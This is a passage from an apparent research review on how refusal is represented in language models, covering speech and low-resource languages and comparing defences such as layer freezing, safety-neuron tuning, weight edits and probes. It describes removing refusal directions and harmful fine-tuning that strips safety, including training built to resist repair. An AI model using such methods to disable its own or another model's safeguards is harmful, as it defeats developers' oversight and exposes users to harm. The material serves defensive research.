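Harmful and harmless speech were almost perfectly separable at every backbone layer tested, including layer 8, where ablation had about a seventieth of the effect it had at layer 16. But ablating the directions at layers 8 to 15 together lowered the margin by 6.01. Later layers may compensate when only one early layer is disturbed, although ablation at layer 15 alone has a large effect and could explain much of the drop.

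The model still needs its speech components to process the request, and replacing the encoder's output with zeros lowered the margin by 4.7. But removing even 16 dimensions at the projector lowered it by only 0.14. This test could have missed a signal that is spread more widely or that varies during the recording. In the other models too, the backbone had far larger effects than the tested interface with the speech components.

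Foo and Lee also gave Qwen2.5-Omni's backbone the same requests as text and computed a direction from those. Removing this text direction while the model processed speech had 99% of the effect of removing the speech direction. Removing the speech direction while the model processed typed requests had 73% of the effect of removing the text direction. The backbone therefore seems to use much the same direction for both. The recordings were word-for-word readings, so the model may rely on something like an internal transcript. But shared wording can't be the whole explanation, because the effect on paraphrased recordings was still 75% of the original.

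### From the margin to the reply

The size of the effect depends on the harmless requests used for comparison. Foo and Lee generated their harmless requests from templates, while the harmful ones were naturally worded commands. When they recomputed the direction with naturally worded harmless requests, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79, still much larger than the −0.03 at layer 8. But directions that only separated some harmless requests from others changed the margin by 0.47 on average and by as much as 1.89. The evidence that refusal depends on the middle and later layers is therefore stronger than the evidence that this direction represents harm.

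A lower margin also doesn't necessarily lead to a harmful answer:

| Model | Margin before ablation | Change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 2.97 | −4.22 | 24% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 began with the highest margins, so on these figures they would still favour refusal after ablation. This comparison is rough because the first two columns come from separate runs. Audio Flamingo 3's change in margin cannot be compared with the others because Foo and Lee tested its direction on the same requests they had used to compute it. None of the experiments used recordings of human speakers.

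### Can speech supply a steering vector?

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, concluded that activations from speech are unsuitable for steering. They computed two vectors from spoken requests and added each to the activations of Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio. They also tried a vector derived from written text. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on one set of spoken requests:

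| Vector added | Qwen2-Audio | Kimi-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 15.6 |
| Harmless speech minus harmful speech | 84.0 | 72.4 |
| Refused harmful speech minus answered harmful speech | 90.8 | 30.7 |
| Derived from a written refusal | 10.8 | 10.0 |

The first speech vector points the opposite way from the usual refusal direction. Adding it should make a request seem less harmful to the model, so more harmful answers would be expected if the speech direction works. The second vector points towards refusal, and its failure is better evidence for the researchers' conclusion. However, the refused and answered requests may also have differed in subject or wording, which would make that vector unreliable.

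Lin and colleagues blame the way models represent speech. In a two-dimensional map of Qwen2-Audio's activations, harmful and harmless text overlapped in early layers and separated in the middle layers, while harmful and harmless speech were separate throughout. They argue that speech therefore has no shared region through which steering could move a request. But Foo and Lee raised Qwen2.5-Omni's margin on harmless requests by 7.24 when they added a direction computed from speech. So a direction computed from speech can be effective in at least one model, judging by the first token of the reply.

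To derive the successful vector, Lin and colleagues added the written sentence "I cannot assist with that" to harmful spoken requests and measured how the activations changed. They then removed the parts of the vector that were prominent in harmless requests, to limit over-refusal. The result shows that a written refusal can supply a signal that makes the backbone refuse spoken requests. It does little to show whether the models had recognised those requests as harmful.

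### How the projector affects later training

Two speech models can share a backbone and still lose their refusals in different ways. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* compares Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, both built on Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained them on harmless spoken questions whose content was closest to that of harmful requests, and separately on transcripts of the same questions. They kept the speech encoders fixed. The table shows the percentage of spoken harmful requests that drew harmful answers, for training on the closest quarter of the questions:

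| Model | Before training | After training on speech | After training on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7 | 20.2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | 9.4 | 16.4 |

The researchers attribute the difference to the projector. In Audio Flamingo 3, it compresses speech into a narrow region of the backbone's input space, far from typed text. No safety training on speech has reinforced refusal in that region, and training on speech changes how the backbone responds there. Training on text has little effect there. Qwen2.5-Omni has no compressing projector, so speech stays closer to text, and training on text disturbs responses that refusal of spoken requests also depends on.

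Measurements inside the models fit this explanation. In Audio Flamingo 3, training on speech weakened the refusal signal in layers 20 to 26, while training on text preserved it. In Qwen2.5-Omni, training on text weakened it more than training on speech did. But the refusal direction for Qwen2.5-Omni is a poor estimate, because it came from comparing 519 refused requests with the only one the model answered. The two models also differ in their earlier training, and nobody has tested the explanation by swapping their projectors.

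This is compatible with Foo and Lee's finding that little depends on the projector's own direction. A projector can determine where speech enters the backbone's input space, and therefore which training disturbs refusal, without containing a refusal direction itself.

The researchers conclude that the trained models still recognised harm but no longer refused. The unchanged encoder shows only that the same information still reached the backbone. Better evidence comes from one test in which adding a written instruction to refuse harmful requests cut harmful answers to near zero, even in versions that training had badly affected. The models could still refuse when told to, so the failure probably lay between recognising harm and refusing.

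### A direction shared across languages

The main evidence that languages share a refusal mechanism comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 languages and computed refusal directions in several of them. Removing the English direction made models answer more harmful requests in every language. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction had nearly the same effect, and most compliance rates approached or exceeded 90 per cent.

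The directions were also roughly parallel across languages. This may partly be a selection effect, because the researchers computed each direction only from harmful requests that the model already leaned towards refusing in that language.

A model can share a refusal direction across languages and still refuse harmful requests less often in some of them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9 per cent of harmful requests in English, 29.2 per cent in Korean and 82.9 per cent in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to weaker separation between harmful and harmless requests outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups are compact and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. In Llama, the score was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.32 for four other languages. In Gemma 2 9B, the scores were much closer, at 0.31 for English and between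 0.23 and 0.29 for the others.

However, Llama's separation score was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), although it complied with only 3.5 per cent of harmful requests in German. Wang and colleagues point out that harmful requests in Yoruba form a compact group, which raises the score even when that group is close to the group of harmless requests. This measure of separation therefore can't explain the largest failure in their data.

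### Low-resource languages

Yoruba was the only language in that study with clearly limited resources for training language models. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and tested them on Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests with which the model complied:

| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
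|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

Compliance in Bashkir and Tajik had little room to rise, so Ivanova calculated what share of the remaining refusals each ablation removed:

share removed = (compliance after − compliance before) / (100 − compliance before)

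Removing the English direction cut the remaining refusals by 81 per cent in Bashkir and 89 per cent in Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction did not reduce refusals in Tajik, and removing the Bashkir direction more than doubled refusals in Bashkir. The directions therefore transferred mainly from languages in which the model usually refuses to those in which it rarely does.

Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably control refusal in any language, although the Tajik direction did remove 63 per cent of the remaining refusals in Belarusian and 30 per cent in English.

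The method may also have missed better directions. Ivanova took all the directions from layer 30, where the Bashkir one was almost at right angles to the English one. But the Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at around layers 20 to 25. The study covers one model and relies on machine translations, which Ivanova checked using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

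Adding the English direction reduced compliance from 88 to 41 per cent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 per cent in Tajik. The model could therefore refuse many requests in these languages, but those requests did not trigger a refusal on their own.

### Different neurons, one direction

At the level of neurons, refusal looks much less universal. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues searched for safety neurons separately in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese. They measured

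overlap = neurons found in both languages / neurons found in the second language

The overlap was typically below 30 per cent, and they concluded that safety does not transfer between languages.

But a 30 per cent overlap is far more than the about 1 per cent expected by chance between sets this small. Some of the difference may also be unrelated to language, since Li and colleagues found that the same search returns different neurons for different sets of harmful requests.

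The neurons involved in refusal can differ between languages and still contribute to the same direction. Suppose a model refuses when the signal along its refusal direction exceeds 6. In English, ten neurons contribute 1 unit each, for a total of 10. In Thai, ten neurons contribute 0.7 units each, for a total of 7, and three of them are also among the English ten. Removing the direction stops refusals in both languages. Disabling all ten Thai neurons reduces the English total to 7, so the model still refuses in English. Disabling only the three shared neurons has the same effect on English but reduces the Thai total to 4.9, so the model stops refusing in Thai.

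In a similar experiment, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, identified safety neurons in the attention weights for English and six other languages, then disabled those that each language shared with English. In Qwen3-8B, the rate of harmful answers in languages other than English rose from 18.1 to 27.6 per cent on one test, compared with 18.4 per cent when random neurons were disabled. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 34.3 to 40.7 per cent.

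The researchers describe this as comparable to disabling all of a language's safety neurons, but disabling them all raised harmful answers on the same test by 26 and 37 points. Those averages include English, so the comparison is not exact, but the shared neurons still appear to carry only part of the refusal signal. Languages that shared more neurons with English also tended to be safer.

Safety neurons may vary more with the language of the input than with its form, such as image or text. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports that the neurons for image and text risks overlap by 70 to 80 per cent within one language, but only moderately between languages. Safety neurons found in German also worked better for French and Spanish than those found in Chinese.

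### Too little understanding or too weak a signal?

A model may not understand a request well enough for refusal to become relevant. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested whether four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could identify the goal of a request. They did so for 99.2 per cent of English requests, but for only 10 to 48 per cent in four lower-resource languages. They gave fewer harmful answers in those languages (52.7 per cent, compared with 64.3 per cent in English) because more of their replies failed to answer the request, not because they refused more.

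A low rate of harmful answers can therefore make a model look safer than it is. Ivanova's compliance rates can overstate the risk, because they count every reply that isn't a refusal as compliance, including confused ones.

In other cases, a model represents a request as harmful but fails to refuse it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* extends Wang and colleagues' requests to 23 languages. Across three models, refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9 per cent in high-resource languages to 43.9 per cent in low-resource ones. Yet a harmfulness direction computed from ten high-resource languages separated harmful from harmless requests in the other languages, usually with an AUROC above 0.85.

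The signal was weaker in low-resource languages, where harmful requests scored lower along the direction on average. Suppose a model refuses requests that score above 5. In English, harmful requests score 8 to 10 and harmless ones 0 to 2. In another language, harmful requests score 3 to 4 and harmless ones 0 to 1. The direction still ranks every harmful request in that language above every harmless one, giving an AUROC of 1, but the model refuses none of the harmful ones. In the real models, adding the direction restored many refusals, and lower-resource languages needed a larger addition. The models still didn't refuse some requests, so a weak signal is not the only cause.

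The high AUROC may partly reflect differences in phrasing, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) used a stricter comparison, pairing each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of similar structure and length, in 18 languages. In mid-resource languages, probes still separated the two groups with an AUROC of at least 0.85, even where the models often answered harmful requests. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUROC fell towards chance in the late layers.

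Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the harm signal is too weak to trigger refusal in mid-resource languages, and that recognition of harm breaks down in the lowest-resource ones. But they read the activations at the end of the template, where Cao and colleagues found that the harm signal fades when refusal weakens, so the models might still have recognised some of the harm at the end of the request. Of the five English refusal directions in Ifebi and colleagues' study, only one also separated harmful from harmless requests well in other languages, and it failed in the lowest-resource group.

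### Refusal that fails late in the network

Kompella and Mahajan traced the failure further in Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model that reasons before it answers. They used 100 harmful requests and their harmless counterparts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. At layer 11 of 19, the harm directions for different Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, and the average between English and the Indian languages was 0.90. A probe there could identify the language of a request only 40 per cent of the time, down from 99.6 per cent at layer 1.

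Refusals came with a change in activations that was almost at right angles to the harm direction and largest in the last layers. Recognition of harm was therefore shared across languages, and the problem seemed to be in turning that recognition into a refusal.

Two interventions support this account. When the researchers added the harm direction at layer 10 at every step of the reply, the model refused 65 per cent of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4 per cent of harmless ones. Adding it in a single pass had no lasting effect, because the signal faded within about two layers. They also found that attention in the last layer worked against refusal. Halving its output restored refusal for 54 per cent of the harmful requests and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

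Still, recognition was weaker in the Indian languages than in English, where the difference between harmful and harmless activations was 1.5 to 1.7 times as large. Strengthening the harm signal also fixed many of the failures. A weak signal may therefore contribute here too, alongside any fault in the later layers.

Kompella and Mahajan suggest that later processing differs by language. At layer 11, the experts whose use was most closely associated with harm had an overlap of 0.43 between English and the Indian languages, where 1 means identical sets. By layer 18 the overlap was 0.03, no more than expected by chance. The pattern recurred in Qwen3-30B-A3B. However, an expert's use is a poor indicator of what it contributes to refusal.

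*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) found a similar pattern in three other models without relying on expert use. Languages shared almost no safety-related features in the early layers and many more in the middle ones. In the late layers, English shared fewer of these features than any other language did.

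## Does knowing the location help make safety more robust?

Several methods for making refusal more robust first locate it in the network. Some then protect that part of the model from later training, some strengthen it, and others spread refusal over more of the model. Most improve safety in their developers' own tests, but knowing the location may contribute little to the improvement. To find out, researchers would have to apply the same treatment to an equally large part of the model elsewhere, and few have done so.

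### Why ordinary training erodes refusal

Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model for a narrower job, such as solving maths problems. This training adjusts the weights to better predict the example replies. Those replies rarely include refusals, so the training mostly rewards the model for answering straight away and does little to preserve its refusals. It can also change weights that serve both refusal and the new task to suit the new task.

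Zhao, Zhang and colleagues trained two chat models on school maths problems. The rate of harmful answers rose from 0 to 41 per cent in Llama2-7B-Chat and from 36 to 79 per cent in Mistral-7B-Instruct. They attribute the increase to an overlap between safety neurons and "foundation neurons", which the model uses for all kinds of text.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning disturbs the refusal directions most in the middle-to-late layers, and describes a training method that keeps those directions stable. Stronger settings preserved more refusals, but the strongest made the model worse at its new task.

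Some harmless-looking training examples damage safety more than others. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) finds these examples using activations from the layers most sensitive to safety, and removing them reduced the damage. Because this method uses the location to screen data before training, the location doesn't have to stay the same during training.

### Freezing the place

Another remedy is to freeze the weights that matter for refusal during fine-tuning. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* freezes its band of middle layers, and reports that the models kept much more of their safety than under full fine-tuning and performed equally well.

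Wei and colleagues had less success with single weights. They froze the weights in Llama2-7B-chat that scored highest for refusal, then trained the rest on ordinary instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that drew no refusal phrase:

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 19% | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 48% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
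| 67% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing weights helped when there were only ten training examples, and even then, freezing had to cover about half the model to make a large difference. Wei and colleagues suggest that training builds new pathways around the frozen weights.

Both studies trained on ordinary instructions, so the type of training data doesn't explain the disagreement. One possible reason is that Wei and colleagues froze weights scattered across the network. The other weights in the same layers could still change, which could alter what the frozen weights received and how much their output counted. By contrast, a fully frozen layer responds to a given input as it did before. Wei and colleagues also measured safety by counting refusal phrases, so a safe reply without those phrases would have looked like a failure.

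Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, put freezing to a harder test. (They are not the Lee and colleagues who studied toxicity in GPT-2.) They froze the layers that *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* had identified in four models, and trained the rest on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. As a control, they froze the same number of layers elsewhere. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused, as a range over three training runs:

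| Model | Before training | Nothing frozen | Published layers frozen | Other layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 98–100 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 99–100 | 1–13 | 0–10 | 5–14 |
| Gemma 2B | 93–97 | 1–9 | 12–19 | 4–15 |
| Phi-3-mini | 99–100 | 1 | 1–5 | 0–3 |

Freezing the published layers preserved few refusals, and in none of the models was it clearly better than freezing others.

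### The damage moves

Those layers might have been the wrong ones, so Lee and colleagues also did their own search for where refusal is located in six models. They first damaged each model with harmful examples. They then copied the undamaged model's full activations into the damaged one at a single layer, for every token of the reply. Copying at an early layer did little, but copying at or beyond a certain depth made the model start refusing again. In Llama-3.1-8B, that depth was about halfway through the network.

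They then froze every layer up to that depth, 18 of Llama's 32, and repeated the training with 100 harmful examples. Llama refused 0 to 1 per cent of harmful requests, down from 92 to 96 per cent before training. The other five models also lost almost all their refusals.

In Llama, a second round of copying showed that the depth at which refusal returned had moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. Unable to change the first half of the network, the training had disrupted refusal in the second half. The original measurement was still correct, since restoring the activations at layer 15 did restore refusal after unrestricted training. But refusal also depends on the layers after 15, and training can still disrupt those when the earlier layers are protected. Hase and colleagues had found a similar gap for facts, where tracing didn't predict which layer was best to edit.

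Freezing did work against small amounts of harmful data. With five or ten harmful examples, the frozen Llama refused nearly as often as the original, but by 25 examples the protection had collapsed. In all four models that Lee and colleagues tested with few examples, freezing the located layers preserved more refusals on average than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere. This is some of the best evidence that targeting the right location can make a remedy more effective.

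When 5 per cent of the training examples were harmful, the frozen Llama still refused 74 to 92 per cent of harmful requests and learned its task. When 15 per cent were harmful, it refused only 8 to 14 per cent of harmful requests. For a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data, freezing can therefore limit the harm from a few bad examples included by accident, but not from a customer who chooses how many to include. Both earlier findings fit this pattern, because freezing can work under light training and fail under heavier training.

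Even the failed freezes had some effect that refusal counts don't measure. Across the six models, the share of replies that contained no refusal phrase but that Llama Guard 3 judged safe rose from 7 to 30 per cent. Two-thirds of these replies included a legal or ethical warning.

Lee and colleagues also tried to repair the damaged models. They split the change to each weight matrix into simpler changes, each along one direction, and removed the two largest. This brought refusal back to between 76 and 100 per cent in four models. But when the damaging training in Llama ran for eight passes through the data instead of three, refusal recovered to only about a third of its original rate. Training designed to withstand the repair reduced the recovery to zero.

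### Training only the safety neurons

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues used their map to strengthen refusal instead of shielding it. Their method, SN-Tune, trains a model on 50 harmful requests paired with refusals and changes only the safety neurons, about 0.5 per cent of the parameters. Training takes a few minutes. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over plain harmful requests and three kinds of prompt attack:

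| Model | Before | After SN-Tune |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruction | 65.5 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 70.8 | 4.5 |
| Vicuna-13B | 93.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama2-7B base model | 98.8 | 5.3 |

Scores on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics rose slightly in most cases. The safety improvements are large for so little training, but they are mainly compared with those from a different safety method, which trains other parameters on other data. Without a comparison that trains the same number of random neurons on the same 50 examples, the results can't show that the safety neurons were the right ones to train. A neuron that isn't currently needed for refusal could still learn to produce it. In Wang and Veitch's study, optimised edits to random attention heads often worked for truthfulness.

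The ability tests are also a poor measure of over-refusal, since a model can answer maths problems and still decline harmless questions about medicines or weapons. Even a broken model can have a harmful-answer rate of zero. When the researchers trained the Llama2 base model for ten passes instead of one, its harmful answers and its ability score both fell to zero.

A variant called RSN-Tune offers better evidence that the choice of neurons matters. It trains only those safety neurons that are not also foundation neurons, so that later training is less likely to disturb them. The researchers prepared models with each method and then trained them on the maths problems. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers afterwards:

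| Model | No preparation | SN-Tune | RSN-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 41 | 38 | 26 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 79 | 72 | 41 |

Maths scores were similar in all three cases. The safety training lasted better when it left out the shared neurons, even though fewer neurons were trained. But this is stronger evidence that the foundation neurons were identified correctly than that the safety neurons were, because training any neurons that maths training leaves alone might have worked as well. The protection was also only partial, because, according to Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, there were too few separate safety neurons to prevent all the damage.

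### Writing the refusal direction into the weights

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, reversed the experiment in which Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction by editing weights. They computed the direction from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, then changed every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W + α × ŝ × w̄ᵀ

Here ŝ is the direction scaled to length 1, w̄ is the average of the matrix's rows, and α sets the strength. For any input, the new term moves the output along ŝ by α times the average entry of the matrix's original output. If the original output is (2, −1, 5), the average is 2, and with α at 0.1 the edit adds 0.2 units along ŝ. A negative average would reverse the direction, so the edit is less uniform than steering with a fixed vector.

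In nine chat models, the edit raised the share of harmful requests that drew a safe reply, with the largest gains in the models that had been weakest. In Yi-6B, this share rose from 81.3 to 99.5 per cent, while compliance with ordinary instructions fell from 99.6 to 97.7 per cent. Compliance fell further in the smallest Qwen model, from 98.6 to 91.4 per cent. On one collection of prompt attacks, the success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90.7 to 36.7 per cent. Most ability test scores changed by less than a point. However, the ordinary instructions came from a general collection, so the compliance figures cover few harmless requests that sound dangerous.

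A test on four "uncensored" models, which their developers had trained to ignore safety, shows how much depends on the direction. These models refused too little to supply a good direction by themselves, so Abu Shairah and colleagues added an instruction to refuse harmful requests while they computed it. They removed the instruction before testing. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that drew a safe reply:

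| Uncensored model | Unedited | Direction computed with the instruction | Direction computed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.5 | 46.0 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.0 | 86.0 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8 | 100.0 | 88.9 |
| Mistral 24B | 64.4 | 92.0 | 47.8 |

The same edit with a poorly computed direction made three of the four models less safe. This makes it unlikely that just any edit of this kind would improve safety, though it doesn't replace a test with a random direction. The method depends on finding the right direction in activation space, but not on finding particular layers or neurons, because it changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream.

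### Spreading refusal over more attention heads

If refusal depends on a few components, an attack only has to disrupt those. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this weakness and tried to remove it. They ranked attention heads by the size of their output along the refusal direction and disabled the highest-ranked ones. Disabling a moderate number sharply increased harmful answers in four chat models.

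Their remedy is a form of dropout. They trained each model on 256 harmful requests paired with its original replies, while switching off a random half of the attention heads. The model therefore had to learn to refuse with whichever heads remained. They left all heads on for ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other behaviour.

After this training, harmful answers rose much more gradually as the researchers disabled the top-ranked heads. The models also resisted prompt attacks far better. Across four attack methods, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers fell from 74–100 per cent to at most 1.3 per cent, and Qwen2's fell from 75–100 per cent to between 0.7 and 21 per cent. The refusal rate on a difficult set of harmless requests changed by at most 2.4 percentage points, although Llama 2 and Llama 3 already refused most of these requests before the training. Knowledge scores changed by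 little more than a point.

Finding these heads motivated the method, but Huang and colleagues applied dropout in every layer because they feared that concentrating on those heads would tie the method to one model's layout. Their main comparison is with models that received neither dropout nor the extra safety training, so some of the gain may come from the training rather than from dropout. Disabling heads in a model that had received the same training without dropout would separate the two effects.

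### Tying recognition to refusal

*HARC* addresses cases where a model registers a request as harmful but doesn't refuse it, or refuses a request it doesn't register as harmful. It uses one pair of directions for harmfulness and refusal while the model reads the prompt, and another pair during the first 32 tokens of the reply. The second pair matters because some prompt attacks hide the harm in the request, so the harm signal appears only once the model is writing the answer.

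The method trains a small set of added weights. At a few chosen layers, it measures how closely the activations align with each direction, using cosine similarity. For a harmful prompt, the penalty is

penalty = max(0, m − harm alignment) + max(0, m − refusal alignment)

where m is the smallest alignment that avoids a penalty. Suppose m is 0.5. A prompt with a harm alignment of 0.6 and a refusal alignment of 0.1 incurs a penalty of 0.4, all of it from the missing refusal signal. For harmless prompts, the method penalises any positive alignment with either direction. Two further terms teach the model to write refusals to harmful requests and keep its replies to harmless ones close to the original.

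The researchers compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. The figures are percentages. The first column averages four kinds of prompt attack, the second covers harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the third averages five tests of ability:

| Model and training | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untreated | 43.0 | 10.9 | 66.8 |
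| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7 | 23.9 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9.2 | 3.5 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untreated | 63.2 | 9.1 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7 | 33.9 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3 | 2.6 | 71.7 |

HARC stopped more attacks than ordinary fine-tuning and caused much less over-refusal. Another method in the comparison cut successful attacks on Qwen to 1.9 per cent, but the model then refused every harmless request in the over-refusal test.

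HARC and ordinary fine-tuning used the same examples but different training objectives. Only HARC included a term that keeps replies to harmless requests close to the original model's, and that term alone could explain much of the difference in over-refusal and ability. Testing HARC with random directions, or with the same directions at other layers, would show how much the coupling itself adds.

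The failures fit the theory. HARC worked least well against attacks that disguise a request as computer code, which still succeeded 29 per cent of the time in Llama, compared with 35 per cent before HARC. The untreated model had only a weak signal that these requests were harmful, so HARC had little to connect to refusal. HARC is also easy to undo, since training on about 160 harmful examples was enough. The paper suggests that HARC is easier to reverse because the change is narrow, which also spares the model's other abilities.

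### Reading the signal directly

A developer can also use a probe to read the harm signal and block harmful requests, whether or not the model refuses them. Latent Guard works this way. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a linear probe multiplies 4,096 numbers by fixed weights and adds the results, while the model performs billions of multiplications for each token.

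Probes can keep working after a model stops refusing, but they need maintenance. Lee and colleagues trained probes on six models, then tested the same probes after further training on 100 harmful examples had removed almost all of the models' refusals. AUROC was still between 0.75 and 0.995, although a simple word-counting classifier reached about 0.84 on the same prompts. Base models separated the prompts nearly as well, as in Zhou and colleagues' work.

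The probes did much worse with their original cut-offs, classifying at most 60 per cent of prompts correctly in 49 of 72 tests, because training had shifted all the scores. Harmful prompts can still score higher than harmless ones without reaching the cut-off, as with requests in low-resource languages.

A developer could reset the cut-off using only harmless prompts, which are easy to collect. When Lee and colleagues did this in four models, accuracy ranged from 45 to 97 per cent. Two-thirds of the test prompts were harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 67 per cent, more than the worst recalibrated probes. A probe on a fine-tuned model therefore needs to be tested again on harmful prompts as well as harmless ones. Cao and colleagues' results showed that probes also need fresh testing on unfamiliar kinds of request.

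False alarms matter more in a deployed system than in a balanced test. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 90 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it flags 900 harmful and 9,990 harmless ones. If the system blocked everything the probe flagged, most of the blocked requests would be harmless, but the probe could still select requests for a slower, more accurate classifier to check.

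### Testing whether the location matters

A fair test of a location-based remedy needs at least three versions of the model: one with the remedy at the located place, one with the same remedy at an equally large place chosen at random, and one with the same training and no restriction on place. Work by Lee and colleagues illustrates the need for controls. They tested a repair that keeps only the part of a weight change that fits the model's safety training. The repair worked better than shrinking the whole change by a matching amount when the harmful training was ordinary, but no better when the training was designed to get around the repair.

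Evaluators should measure refusal and harmful content along with any probe score. They should also vary the amount of harmful training data, since a freeze tested with only five harmful examples would have appeared to work. Their tests should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because one of Lee and colleagues' repairs restored refusal to 98 per cent but also made the model refuse 66 per cent of harmless requests.

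Each input route needs its own test, with harmful and harmless requests in the same form. The main results for SN-Tune, the weight edit, attention-head dropout and HARC all come from text, and the HARC paper leaves multimodal models to future work. Remedies that train particular neurons may transfer poorly between languages, which seem to share few safety neurons. Remedies based on a direction are more likely to transfer, since much the same direction affects refusal across languages and input routes. But images in general push activations along that direction. Strengthening it in the weights without a correction like the one MARS uses could therefore make a model refuse ordinary photographs, which a test on typed requests would not detect.
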